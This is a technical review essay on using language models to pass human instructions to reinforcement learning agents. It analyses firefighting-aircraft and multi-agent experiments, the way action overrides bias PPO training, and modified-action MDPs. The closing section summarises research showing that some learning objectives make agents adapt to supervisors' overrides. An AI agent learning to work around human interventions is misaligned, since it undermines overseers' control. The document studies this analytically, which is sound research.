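# Language models as intermediaries between human instructions and reinforcement learning agents

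## The human, the language model and the learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that high scores become more frequent. Agents trained this way can fly simulated aircraft, make robots walk and play strategy games, but most cannot follow instructions in ordinary language. A large language model, which has learned from large amounts of text, can interpret such instructions but is slow and imprecise when it controls a system directly. Since about 2022, researchers have combined the two. A person states a strategy in a sentence, and a language model translates it into a form that a trained agent can execute.

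The language model between the person and the agent is called the *mediator*. The person gives it an *instruction*, and it produces a *directive*, a structured output such as a target location or the name of a skill. The arrangement can fail because the directive, though valid and executable, is not what the person meant (*misread intent*), or because it is based on a situation that has since changed (*stale context*). The arrangement can also disturb what the agent has learned.

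### The learning agent

The agent is the program that picks actions, and the environment is everything it acts upon. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course on reinforcement learning, distinguishes the *state*, a complete description of the world at one moment, from the *observation*, the possibly incomplete description the agent receives. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent in a maze sees only the view ahead, and the same view of a door could come from many places, each calling for a different move.

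A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, nowadays usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. After each action comes a *reward*, a single number. Training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the discounted sum is slightly higher when the agent is faster.

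Two further quantities describe how good a situation is and how good a move is. The *value* V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on. Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards. Their difference is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If a firefighting aircraft's expected return is 10 from its present position, and 13 if it drops its water now, dropping the water has an advantage of 3. Both estimates assume that the policy will make all the later choices, so they may be wrong if something else will make some of them.

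Learning algorithms differ in which experience they can use. In *on-policy* learning, as OpenAI's *Part 2* defines it, each update uses only data collected by the most recent version of the policy. *Off-policy* learning can use data from any point in training, regardless of how the agent was choosing its actions at the time. Off-policy methods learn more from each recorded step but tend to be less stable.

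*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy method that works in a loop. The current policy acts for a while, then the algorithm estimates the advantage of each recorded action and makes actions with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable. It goes over the same batch several times before collecting a new one. This reuse reduces the amount of data needed, but it can also change the policy drastically because of a few lucky steps.

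PPO addresses this problem by tracking the ratio of the new policy's probability for the recorded action to the old policy's. Suppose the old policy dropped water in a certain situation with probability 0.10 and the drop turned out well. Raising the probability to 0.12 gives a ratio of 1.2. At the usual setting, the objective stops increasing beyond that point, which discourages larger changes. If the ratio has moved in the harmful direction, the objective still counts the full loss. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. The negative sign comes from one task on which the unlimited version did disastrously, but the difference is large anyway. PPO divides by the old policy's probability on the assumption that the old policy chose the recorded action.

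Reinforcement learning is harder when several agents learn together. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, by Wang, Fang and colleagues, describes a cooperative setting in which each agent picks its own action, the combination is the *joint action*, and all the agents work for one *team reward*. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so it keeps changing as they learn, and an action that used to work may fail because a teammate now behaves differently. The team reward also doesn't show how much each agent contributed. Some systems simplify training by using one policy for all agents. In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (Siedler and Gemp, 2025), a language model overrides the actions of simulated firefighting aircraft, and the system pools the experience of all the aircraft into a single update of a shared policy. An intervention on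 one aircraft therefore affects the training of all of them.

### The mediator, and where its output enters

The mediator can be written as a function:

d = M(i, c, h)

The instruction is i, the *context snapshot* c describes the situation facing the mediator, h is the history of earlier instructions, directives and outcomes, and d is the directive the mediator produces. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a version without the history, in which a plan is a function of observations and a language instruction, and stresses that the plan is not yet an executable action. The *executor*, which may be a learned policy or an ordinary script, turns the plan into action.

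The formula includes history because people often give instructions that depend on earlier ones. "Now do the same on the other side", for example, is unclear without the sentence before it. Not every mediator has a memory, however, and Siedler and Gemp remark that both language models they tried would benefit from a record of past tasks.

The formula leaves out time. The mediator computes the directive d from a snapshot, but the directive takes effect somewhat later and may stay in force for many steps. Nothing in the directive shows the snapshot's age, so a directive based on a fire's old position looks exactly like one based on its current position.

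A directive can enter the agent at four places:

1. *The action.* The executor's action goes to the environment in place of the one the policy chose. This is an *override*. The policy needs no new training for it and no input that represents the directive.
2. *The choice of skill or plan.* The agent has a stock of trained behaviours, and the directive names the one to run next or lays out an order for several. The robots of SayCan, a system from 2022, work in this way, with the language model's suggestions weighed against learned estimates of what the robot can do from where it stands.
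3. *The observation.* The directive becomes one more input, so that the policy chooses an action from the observation and the directive together. Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the name "universal policy" to a policy that takes a goal as an input in this manner. Such a policy must have met goals of that sort in training, or the extra numbers will have no useful effect.
4. *The reward.* The person's words change the scores on which the agent trains.

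Where the language model intervenes is a better guide to what can go wrong than the job it does, but surveys usually sort the field differently. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts it by job: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker or generator. This is a reasonable way to organise a literature, but it groups overriding an action with naming a skill as decision-making, although the two have quite different effects on a policy that is still learning. The discussion below covers actions, skills and observations.

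A reward changes what an agent learns to pursue, whereas a directive changes what it is to do now. Wang and colleagues, in their paper for the AAAI conference of 2026, use language models to turn safety rules in plain language into changes to the reward. One language model condenses the rule to a clear sentence. A second converts the rule and a text description of each agent's surroundings into lists of numbers and measures how closely they match, while a third, small language model answers yes or no to whether the agent is breaking the rule. A "yes" in a closely matching situation becomes a cost, and training maximises reward minus weighted cost. With two simulated ant-shaped robots on an easy course, the average cost of actual violations fell from 22.4 to 5.8, while the reward fell from 12.5 to 11.6, a difference within the spread of the runs. The agents that scored 22.4 also had the rule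 among their inputs, but no cost for ignoring it, so the comparison tests the effect of adding the cost. When Wang and colleagues replaced the encoded rule with random numbers, the cost rose to 34.5, so the content of the rule mattered as well. Violations never reached zero, and the paper claims no formal guarantee. An officer in the middle of a fire also could not use the method to give a new instruction quickly, because a changed reward acts only through further training.

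### One instruction, followed to the controls

An officer watching three aircraft might type, "Keep the fire away from the village." The instruction is invented, but the setting is Siedler and Gemp's simulator, in which an island 1,200 units across lies in open water. Each aircraft flies at constant speed and can only steer left or right and drop water if it carries any.

Some information is lost before any machine is involved. The officer presumably has a view on how near is too near, whether the forest on the far side may burn meanwhile, and when the order lapses, but none of this is in the sentence. The simulator's standard reward does define a distance, subtracting 50 when a tree burns within 150 units of the village centre. Siedler and Gemp set this penalty to zero, so a policy trained under their settings gets no reward for protecting the village as such, and the officer's sentence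 is the only source of that goal.

The sample context snapshots that Siedler and Gemp print place each aircraft and each fire in one of nine regions, such as "top left" or "center right". They do not mention the village. Even if they placed it in the center right, the regions would be too coarse to show how close a fire is to it. If the nine regions divide the island evenly, each is 400 units wide, so a fire 100 units from the village centre and another 350 units away could be described in the same words, although only one of them is an emergency by the simulator's standard. The samples also omit the size of the fire and the wind, though the simulator hides the wind from the agents anyway.

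The mediator must now produce a directive from the sentence and the snapshot. If the fire is in the top right, one sensible directive sends two aircraft to the center right to wet the trees around the village, and the third to the fire. The directive leaves out the purpose. "Aircraft 1: center right" is the same whether the aim is to shield houses or to wait for further orders, and it doesn't specify what to do if the wind turns. The mediator can also misread the officer's intent at this step. It might take the sentence to mean "put out the fire" and send all three aircraft to the top right. That directive is well formed, the aircraft can carry it out, and it may even work. But if the fire gets past them, none of them will have wetted the trees near the village, even though the officer asked for that.

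An executor needs a point to fly to rather than a region, and the obvious choice is the region's centre. The corners of a square 400 units wide are about 283 units from its centre, so an aircraft can reach its target exactly and still be almost twice the critical distance from the trees that matter. The conversion also hides the vagueness of the original phrase, because two coordinates look exact.

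Finally, the executor issues steering commands. At every step it compares the aircraft's heading with the direction of the target and outputs a number between −1 and 1. One cannot infer a destination from that number, let alone a village. If the fire moves while the aircraft is on its way, the executor still steers accurately but to the wrong place, a clear example of stale context. Once the aircraft arrives, the policy resumes control and targets what it was rewarded for in training. With the village penalty at zero, it targets burning trees anywhere on the island.

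### Why divide the work at all

Despite such losses, the language model does not fly the aircraft itself, partly because it would be too slow. An episode in this simulator lasts 3,000 steps. If a language model took one second per reply, a figure chosen only for illustration, a single aircraft would need 50 minutes of replies for one episode, and a real fire would keep spreading in the meantime. The delay matters less when the model only sets targets. Song and colleagues note that, for robots whose planner is a model that reads both images and text, the planner's delay mainly affects how quickly the robot gets a new plan, while the loop that controls movement keeps running at its own speed.

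Song and colleagues observe that plans made in language alone often lack a numerically consistent representation of the physical world. A plan can make sense as a sentence but require a robot arm to bend where it has no joint.

The trained policy has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It has practised the physical task many thousands of times and responds at once, but its inputs are fixed. In the wildfire simulator they are eight numbers and a small camera image, with no place for a sentence. One could add a language input and let the agent learn the meaning of words by trial and error. Cao and colleagues explain that the agent would then have to work out what the task is and how to perform it at the same time, which takes far more interaction with the environment. A language model has already learned language in earlier training. *MIRA* (2026), a paper on agents that consult a language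 model sparingly, describes a similar split, in which the language model connects words to the situation and the policy focuses on decisions.

The losses in the village example are an argument against the split. Everything the person wants has to pass through a narrow directive, and whatever does not fit is lost. Song and colleagues also cover vision-language-action models, which take in images and a sentence and produce movements directly, with no directive in between. These models avoid the bottleneck, but they put a large network inside the control loop, where its speed matters at every moment, and they need training on actions as well as words. A mediator makes most sense where a capable policy already exists and people's wishes change faster than anyone can retrain it. Siedler and Gemp address that situation. Their intended user is not an expert in reinforcement learning and wants to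 redirect a system whose goals have shifted slightly.

### Earlier forms of the idea

People wanted to tell learning agents things long before large language models existed. Maclin and Shavlik, in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), let an observer write advice in a simple programming language and built that advice into the agent's neural network. Further learning then refined the advice, and the agent was not bound to follow it. Sutton, Precup and Singh, in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999), gave a formal account of actions that last for many steps, which they called *options*. An option consists of the states in which it may begin, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for ending. The directive "Fly to the center right" has the same form. However, an option's ending condition can refer to anything in the state, including a change in the fire, while a careless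 directive that gives only a target location ends only on arrival.

Agents could follow instructions before large language models existed, but the instructions were seldom in the language people actually speak. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) divides the work of that period into tasks that require language, such as following an instruction, and tasks in which text helps the agent to learn, as a game's manual might. Most of this work used artificial sentences generated from a small grammar and a limited vocabulary, for instance a template asking for the colour of some object in some room, because such sentences are easy to produce and keep the problem manageable. But there is little reason to expect an agent trained on templates to cope with an officer who says "don't let it get anywhere near the houses". Large language models changed this part of the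 problem first. Cao and colleagues cite work by Pang and others in which a language model translates complex instructions into a simple task language, so that the person can speak freely while the agent still receives something close to a template.

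## Firefighting aircraft whose actions a language model overrides

Overriding a trained agent's actions is the most direct way to make it follow an instruction, because the override temporarily replaces the agent's own choices. Siedler and Gemp applied overrides to simulated firefighting aircraft whose policy was still learning. The aircraft earned far more reward with a language model mediator than without one, but it is hard to tell why. The policy may have learned from the interventions, or the mediator may have chosen many of the actions itself.

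### The aircraft and their rewards

Three aircraft share one policy. For each aircraft, the policy receives eight numbers that give its position and heading, whether it carries water, where the nearest tree is and whether that tree is burning. It also receives a colour image of 42 by 42 pixels from a downward-facing camera. An aircraft collects water by flying over the sea, in a strip 150 units wide between the shore and the map boundary. Each trip for water risks a 100-point penalty for crossing that boundary.

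Siedler and Gemp changed the simulator's standard rewards so that putting out trees outweighs everything else:

| Event | Standard reward | Reward in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Putting out a burning tree | up to 5 | up to 1,000 |
| Wetting a tree that is not burning | up to 1 | up to 0.1 |
| Picking up water | 1 | 0.1 |
| The whole fire dies out | 10 | 0 |
| Fire within 150 units of the village centre | −50 | 0 |
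| Each step while the fire burns | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Crossing the boundary | −100 | −100 |

Because the village penalty is zero, the scores do not reflect whether the aircraft protected the village. They are also a poor measure of saved forest, since a team could in principle score well while much of the island burns. Stopping a fire early saves 0.01 points per step, at most 30 over a full episode, while a fire that has spread leaves more burning trees, each worth up to 1,000 points.

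Each run trained the shared policy with PPO for 300,000 steps, equivalent to 100 full-length episodes. With 9,000 steps per batch, the policy received only about 33 updates, so it had little time to learn. The experiment included ten runs of each setup, all on a single desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

### Where the instructions came from

No firefighter, or any other person, gave instructions in this experiment. Siedler and Gemp generated them in two ways, which they call controllers.

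The rule-based controller fills in a template that lists the region of each aircraft and each detected fire, followed by a fixed order to send the aircraft to their closest fire. In the paper's sample snapshots, there is always one fire, so the mediator only has to copy that fire's region into its output once per aircraft, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do.

The natural language controller adds a step before the mediator. A language model, standing in for the human officer, receives a similar snapshot and a request to develop a strategy for extinguishing all fires. Its free-text answer becomes the mediator's instruction. The experiment used two small models, Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control-aligned (seven billion parameters) from Aleph Alpha, where Siedler works, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B Instruct (eight billion). Each setup is listed with only one of them, so presumably the same model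 wrote the strategy and then translated it.

Some of the printed strategies are poor. For a fire in the bottom right, Llama sent the three aircraft to the center left, the center right and the bottom left, none of them to the fire itself, on the grounds that they could reach it quickly from there. In another case, Llama moved an aircraft from the top right to the top center and sent a different one to the top right. The three starting positions match a printed snapshot whose only fire is in the top right, so the plan apparently moved away the one aircraft that was already there. One Pharia strategy assigns the aircraft to three separate fires, though every printed snapshot has only one, and another gives the same aircraft six destinations in a row. The nine printed samples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are relevant when interpreting the scores of the two controllers.

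### From the task list to the controls

The mediator turns the instruction into a list of tasks, each with an aircraft's name and a target location. When the aircraft's first task takes effect, a script rather than the learned policy steers it at every step until it reaches the target. The script also keeps the aircraft from dropping its water on the way. Siedler and Gemp describe no command to drop the water on arrival, so that choice apparently falls to the policy.

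When the mediator intervenes, a cooldown starts. An aircraft that arrives early flies under its own policy until the cooldown ends. If it is still on its way at that point, the mediator may intervene again with a fresh snapshot. The cooldown thus limits how often the language model has to run, and it also limits how old a directive can get. If a flight to the target takes τ steps and the cooldown is f steps, the share of time under override is:

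share = min(τ, f) / f

With a long cooldown, the policy controls the aircraft for longer, but an aircraft can also keep pursuing a target for longer after the fire has moved. Siedler and Gemp leave finding a good balance to future work.

These numbers differ between the paper's two versions. In the revised version, the cooldown is 200 steps and an intervention typically steers an aircraft for about 120 of them, which is 60% of the time, or about 1,800 steps of a 3,000-step episode. In the first version, the cooldown is 300 steps and an intervention lasts about 200, or 67% of the time. In both versions, the policy controls its own aircraft for less than half the time. The first version is also inconsistent about how long the policy flies independently per cooldown, with about 10 steps in the discussion and 100 in the appendix. A figure caption in the revised version still gives the cooldown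 as 300 steps. Both versions have the same results table, so at least one of the two descriptions of these runs must be wrong.

The printed pseudocode matches neither description. Each aircraft has a timer that starts at the cooldown value f. Whenever the timer equals f, the algorithm calls the mediator, replaces the action and resets the timer to f. The timer therefore always equals f, so the algorithm calls the mediator at every step and never reaches the branch that counts the timer down.

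Even if the reset were corrected, an override would last a single step instead of a whole flight, because the countdown branch leaves the policy's action in place. The branch also counts down only while the aircraft is following a task. If the aircraft arrived early, the timer would freeze, and the mediator would not intervene on that aircraft again until the next episode.

The running times show that the experiment cannot have followed the pseudocode, which calls the language model at every step. Rule-based instructions with Llama added 29 minutes to a run of 2.65 hours. Over 300,000 steps, that would be about 6 milliseconds per call, far too little for a model of this size to write a task list. A 200-step cooldown allows 1,500 rounds of intervention in 100 episodes, which would give each round a little over one second, a plausible time. With natural language instructions, the extra time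 is about seven seconds per round. This suggests that the simulation paused while the language model was writing. If so, the fire could still spread enough during the flight to make a directive outdated, but it could not spread while the aircraft waited for a reply, whereas a real fire would keep burning for those seven seconds.

### The scores

| Mediator | Instructions | Episode reward | Tree-extinguishing reward | Hours per run |
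|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 238 ± 14 | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 2.65 |
| Pharia, 7B | Rule-based | 438 ± 43 | 13.75 ± 1.38 | 2.96 |
| Pharia, 7B | Natural language | 372 ± 24 | 5.89 ± 0.79 | 3.99 |
| Llama, 8B | Rule-based | 376 ± 22 | 15.76 ± 1.76 | 3.13 |
| Llama, 8B | Natural language | 331 ± 40 | 6.73 ± 0.81 | 5.72 |

Every setup with a mediator clearly beat the one without. Episode reward rose by 39% to 84%, and the tree-extinguishing reward rose between five and thirteen times. In Siedler and Gemp's table, the rule-based controller is ahead of the natural language controller with both models and on both rewards. Its lead is clear in the tree-extinguishing reward but less certain in the episode reward, where the ranges overlap for both models. The abstract of the paper's first version said that the natural language controller had the stronger effect, which Siedler and Gemp corrected in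 the revised version.

They also conclude that Pharia copes better with structured instructions and Llama with free-form ones, but the table shows a different pattern. Under both kinds of instruction, Pharia has the higher episode reward and Llama has the higher tree-extinguishing reward.

The rule-based controller's lead is not evidence against instructing agents in ordinary language. Some of the free-form strategies sent no aircraft to the fire, an order that a competent person would be unlikely to give. The rewards also favoured the template, which sends aircraft straight to the fire, because putting out a tree earns up to 1,000 points. Several of the printed strategies instead position aircraft to wet trees in the fire's path, a sensible tactic that earns at most 0.1 points per tree.

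The two reward columns are difficult to reconcile. A single tree can bring up to 1,000 points, yet the tree-extinguishing reward never exceeds 16. The episode reward rises by 93 to 199 points, while the tree-extinguishing reward rises by only 5 to 15. The second column may be an average over steps or something else. If both columns use the same scale, most of the improvement came from something other than extinguishing trees. Avoided boundary crossings, at 100 points each, are an obvious candidate, because a script that steers towards a region of the island keeps the aircraft inside the map even if it doesn't help fight the fire.

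Siedler and Gemp repeated the comparison with teams of four, five and six aircraft, using only the rule-based controller. The mediator outperformed the baseline at every team size. Pharia earned slightly more episode reward than Llama. The tree-extinguishing reward fell a little with both models as the team grew, which Siedler and Gemp attribute to coordination problems. A template that sends every aircraft to the closest fire cannot divide the work, and with one fire on the map it will send all six to the same place, so some decline is to be expected.

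### Whose flying earned the reward?

Siedler and Gemp take the scores as evidence that interventions speed up learning and that early interventions help most. The experiment does not establish the first claim. It also did not test the second directly, because no setup restricted interventions to an early or a late part of training.

In the setups with a mediator, the policy trained on different experience than in the baseline, and its actions were overridden for most of the time being scored. To separate these two effects, one could switch the mediator off after training and compare the policy's score with that of a policy trained without one. A higher score would mean that the policy had learned something from the interventions. Siedler and Gemp report no such test, and their scores come from training runs with the mediator active. The aircraft may therefore have earned the extra reward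 without becoming any better at flying alone. They may even have become worse, since the training data contain actions that the policy did not choose, which PPO's update does not account for.

Separating the reward earned under override from the reward earned under the policy would not answer the question either. The script flies an aircraft with a full tank to the fire's region, then returns control to the policy. From there, even a policy that drops water more or less at random will hit burning trees much more often than it would from elsewhere on the island. The simulator records those points at a step when the policy was in control, although the script did the difficult part. This explanation is fairly likely because the baseline's tree-extinguishing reward of 1.18 suggests that the unaided aircraft seldom brought water to a fire. Transport alone could therefore account for a large increase.

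The experiment also lacks a setup in which a plain script picks the targets. Such a script would read the fire's position and send every aircraft there, with the same cooldown and steering. On the printed snapshots, it would produce the same directives as the rule-based controller, unless the language model makes a copying error. If the script also scored 438, the language model would have contributed nothing to that result. This seems to me the most important omission, because the setup with the least use for language scored highest.

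A test with people would have to come after these two. Siedler and Gemp imagine a firefighter at a terminal who reads the aircraft's observations alongside camera and radar data and decides whether to intervene. The natural language controller intervenes on a schedule and works from a few lines of text, so testing it cannot show how well a person would decide when to intervene.

None of this matters much to a user who wants to redirect the aircraft immediately and is willing to leave the mediator running. The experiment shows that a small language model and a steering script, placed on top of a barely trained policy, can push the combined system towards a new reward. It provides no evidence that the policy itself ends up better or can later fly without help.

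### Later systems and the comparisons they ran

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 also place language models above teams of agents. In two of them, learned policies carry out the language model's directives and choose every action. The question for these two is therefore whether something other than a language model could have supplied the directives just as well.

*Many Minds, One Path*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues, describes LLMASC, a system for tasks in which a team of agents has to keep something stable for a long time. Each agent has its own language model. A template turns the agent's sensor readings into a sentence, and the language model outputs a plan from a fixed set, such as keeping the current mode or switching to another. The agents vote, and the winning plan is fed into their learned policies along with each agent's own observations. The main version trains these policies with MAPPO,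 a multi-agent form of PPO.

The tests covered walking robots that carry a load together, traffic lights across a city and voltage control in a power grid. The main measure is the share of test episodes in which the system stays within safe limits throughout:

| System | Walking robots | Traffic lights | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO alone | 54% | 83% | 64% |
| Hand-written rules | 56% | 82% | 56% |
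| LLMASC | 78% | 93% | 75% |
| LLMASC, raw numbers instead of sentences | 36% | 74% | 44% |

Yu and colleagues therefore have a baseline without a language model and a baseline with rules. But the rules replace the whole system, including the learned control of the robots' legs, so their 56% doesn't show how well a rule would do if it only picked the plan and left the movements to the trained policies. None of the reported comparisons tests this. Such a rule might do quite well, since choosing from a short list of plans may not require much understanding of language. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a tenth of the parameters of the models in the wildfire experiment, the walking robots still stayed within limits in 70% of episodes. Yu and colleagues also report no test in which the policies trained with a plan had to work without one.

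The last row of the table shows that with raw sensor readings instead of sentences, the system did worse than plain MAPPO on all three tasks. A mediator with a poor context snapshot can therefore be worse than no mediator, even if the policies beneath it are trained to use its plans.

LLMASC also shows when a slow mediator is tolerable. GPT-4o took about 1.6 seconds to respond. A step lasts 180 seconds in the traffic simulation and 5 seconds in the power grid, so the delay hardly matters there. The walking robots take a step every 0.1 seconds, so a plan arrives about 16 steps late. The plan is still useful because the robots' sensors detect the terrain 25 steps ahead and the terrain doesn't move. The same delay would be a bigger problem with a fire, which may have changed direction by the time the plan arrives.

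Gao, Yang and Hu's system for inspection drones, described in *Graph-Attention Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Guided Grouping*, gives its learned policy even less information. A language model receives a structured description of the task and of each drone's position, speed and surroundings, and returns a group number for each drone. The system converts each number into a list of learned values and adds them to the policy's inputs, along with information about neighbouring drones. An extra training objective makes these values similar within a group and different between groups, so drones that share a policy can still take on different roles. Training also uses the group numbers to help estimate how good a situation is.

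A group number gets its meaning only through training. If the mediator put the same drones together but swapped the numbers of two groups, the policy would receive different inputs for the same grouping. Gao and colleagues report better coordination, fault coverage and inspection times than their baselines. They argue that hand-written grouping rules often miss changes in the environment and how agents depend on each other. Testing that argument would mean keeping the learned policy and assigning the groups by a simple rule, such as distance. An improvement over MAPPO without groups would show only that grouping helps.

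The remaining paper, *CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025), returns to wildfires with a benchmark that includes firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters. Language models write the plans and translate them into commands, and scripts execute the commands, such as walking to a coordinate, cutting a tree or spraying water. Since nothing learns, the benchmark can only provide evidence about translation and timing. Its firefighting tasks deduct one point for each tree destroyed and 20 for each agent lost, losses that the rewards in the aircraft experiment left out.

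Hyun and colleagues tested four existing planning frameworks, all running on GPT-4o, and compared them with a team that does nothing. The frameworks did well on simple tasks, and one of them, CAMON, felled all 18 marked trees on the small map in every run. None did better than the idle team at fighting fires. With eight firefighters and a fire at a known location, they scored between −593 and −636, worse than the idle team's −520. In two tasks where the team first had to find the fire, all four scored exactly the same as the idle team. These results come from three maps per task and a 2024 model, and newer models may well do better.

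The frameworks scored lower than the idle team largely because they lost agents. If both lost the same number of trees, the 73-point gap between the best framework and the idle team corresponds to nearly four firefighters. Experiments in which fire cannot destroy the simulated aircraft, such as Siedler and Gemp's, cannot show that a bad directive may lose agents.

The idle team is a useful baseline, but Hyun and colleagues did not include a scripted planner that sends each firefighter with a full tank to the nearest fire. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the language models planned badly or the tasks were too hard for any planner using these executors.

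Their observations of the teams do point to bad planning, particularly stale context. When the fire broke through a line a team had established, most agents kept following the old plan, and the fire often destroyed them. In two of the frameworks, an agent busy with a long action normally gets no new plan until it finishes. The other two produce new actions at every step but scored no better against the fire, so long-lasting directives don't seem to explain the problem. All four also include a record of past actions in their prompts. Siedler and Gemp expected such a memory to help their mediators, but in these teams it may have made the language models more likely to repeat the plan they already had.

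## What overriding does to the agent's learning

When a mediator overrides an agent during training, the training record contains actions that the policy did not choose. In Siedler and Gemp's pseudocode for the firefighting aircraft, the mediator's action replaces the policy's, and the algorithm stores the step like any other and passes the whole batch to PPO. PPO treats every stored action as the current policy's choice, although the mediator chose the action in more than half of the aircraft's steps. Overriding can do anything from speeding up learning to stopping it completely, depending on how often the mediator intervenes, what is logged and which learning algorithm is used.

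### Where PPO's assumption fails

For each recorded action a in state s, PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio

r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Dividing by the old probability corrects for how often each action appears in the batch. An action that the new policy would take more often than the old one is too rare there, so it gets a weight above 1. This works only if actions appear as often as π_old would produce them. When a mediator overrides the agent, they appear at some other rate, b(a | s), and the correct weight is π_new / b. The algorithm cannot detect the error because it can calculate π_old for any action, even one the policy would almost never take.

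A minimal example shows the size of the error. In a single state, "right" returns 10 and "left" returns 2, and the episode ends after either. The policy picks right with probability p = 0.1, so it expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The advantage of right is 7.2 and that of left is −0.8. One adjustable number, the *logit* z, sets the probability through p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so raising z makes right more likely. Each recorded "right" contributes (1 − p) times its advantage to the gradient on z, and each "left" contributes −p times its advantage. When the policy acts for itself, the expected gradient is

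0.1 × 0.9 × 7.2 + 0.9 × (−0.1) × (−0.8) = 0.72

Now let the mediator force right every time, while the value estimate is still 2.8. The uncorrected gradient is

1 × 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48

This is nine times too large. It happens to point the right way, because the mediator chose the better action.

But the value estimate is also learning. Every recorded return is 10, so the estimate climbs from 2.8 towards 10. Once it reaches 10, the advantage of right is zero and so is the gradient. The policy then stops improving, even though the training scores stay at 10. If the estimate reaches 10 before the policy has changed much, the policy still picks right one time in ten and earns only 2.8 once the mediator is gone.

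In practice the policy will improve somewhat while the value estimate converges. Suppose the value estimate closes half of the remaining gap after each update and the policy moves z by a tenth of the gradient. The policy then ends up choosing right about 27% of the time and earns roughly 4.2 on its own. How much it keeps depends on how fast it learns relative to the value estimate, and designers don't set those two learning rates with this in mind.

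A mediator that intervenes only some of the time does less damage. Let b be the share of occasions on which right is executed, whether the policy or the mediator chose it. Once the value estimate has settled at the average of the recorded returns, the uncorrected gradient is 8b(1 − b). With b = 1 it is zero, as before. If the mediator steps in at random 60% of the time, b is 0.64 and the gradient is 1.84, more than double the correct 0.72. The policy now learns from both outcomes, with more examples of the good one than it would have produced alone. Siedler and Gemp's claim that interventions speed up learning is therefore possible in principle, even without correction. But this example has only one decision and a mediator that is always correct. In longer tasks, help that arrives later also distorts the value of earlier moves.

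PPO's limit on the ratio, known as clipping, mainly changes how fast this happens. With the usual limit of 1.2, a single update should raise the probability of choosing right from 0.10 to about 0.12, whether the gradient was 0.72 or 6.48. Nine such updates in a row still take it past 0.5. The limit applies to the ratio between the new policy and the old one, which does not include the mediator's behaviour. Clipping also cannot restore a gradient that has fallen to zero.

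With continuous actions such as steering, clipping can limit the policy to learning from the mediator in very small steps. Suppose a policy draws its steering from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the script steers at the maximum of 1. Moving the centre by 0.01 raises the ratio to 1.28. The further a useful action is from those the policy usually takes, the less the policy can move towards it in one update.

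### Which action the log should store

A system could store the action that the policy proposed instead of the one that the environment received. The ratio would then be valid, because the policy chose the recorded actions, but whenever the mediator overrode the policy, the recorded reward would come from a different action. In the example, the policy proposes left nine times out of ten. When the mediator executes right instead, the log records left with the reward of 10 that right earned.

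With the value estimate at 2.8, each recorded "left" lowers the logit by 0.1 × 7.2 = 0.72, and each recorded "right" raises it by 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48. Lefts are nine times as common, so these changes cancel on average and the policy learns nothing, though it drifts at random in any single batch. This is correct in one sense, because proposals don't affect the reward while the mediator forces right, but it doesn't help a policy that will later have to act alone.

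Siedler and Gemp's pseudocode stores the executed action, but it differs from their experiment in other ways, so the actual program may have worked differently. For example, if the simulator applied the override internally, the training software would have received only the proposed actions. It would be better to log both actions, a flag showing which one the environment received, and the probability that the mediator would have chosen that action.

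### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put the problem in general form. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and a rule P_S for the probability of each next state. Langlois and Everitt add one element, P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. The agent's own rule π is the *virtual policy*, and the behaviour that the environment actually receives is the *empirical policy*:

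π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s)

In the example, the virtual policy picks right with probability 0.1 and the empirical policy with probability 1. P_A depends on the entire policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a policy before deciding whether to let it act. P_A does not depend on history, so to describe a mediator with a cooldown, the state would have to include the timer and the current target.

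Without overrides, several ways of stating the goal of learning all lead to an optimal policy. With overrides they come apart:

| Objective | What it assumes about the next action | Effect of overrides on the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Nothing; it compares the total scores of whole policies | Adapts to them |
| Bellman optimality | The best available action follows | Ignores them |
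| Virtual policy value | The policy's own choice follows | Ignores them |
| Empirical policy value | The action actually executed follows | Adapts to later overrides, ignores the current one |

Bellman optimality is the objective behind Q-learning, a widely used off-policy method. It requires that

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

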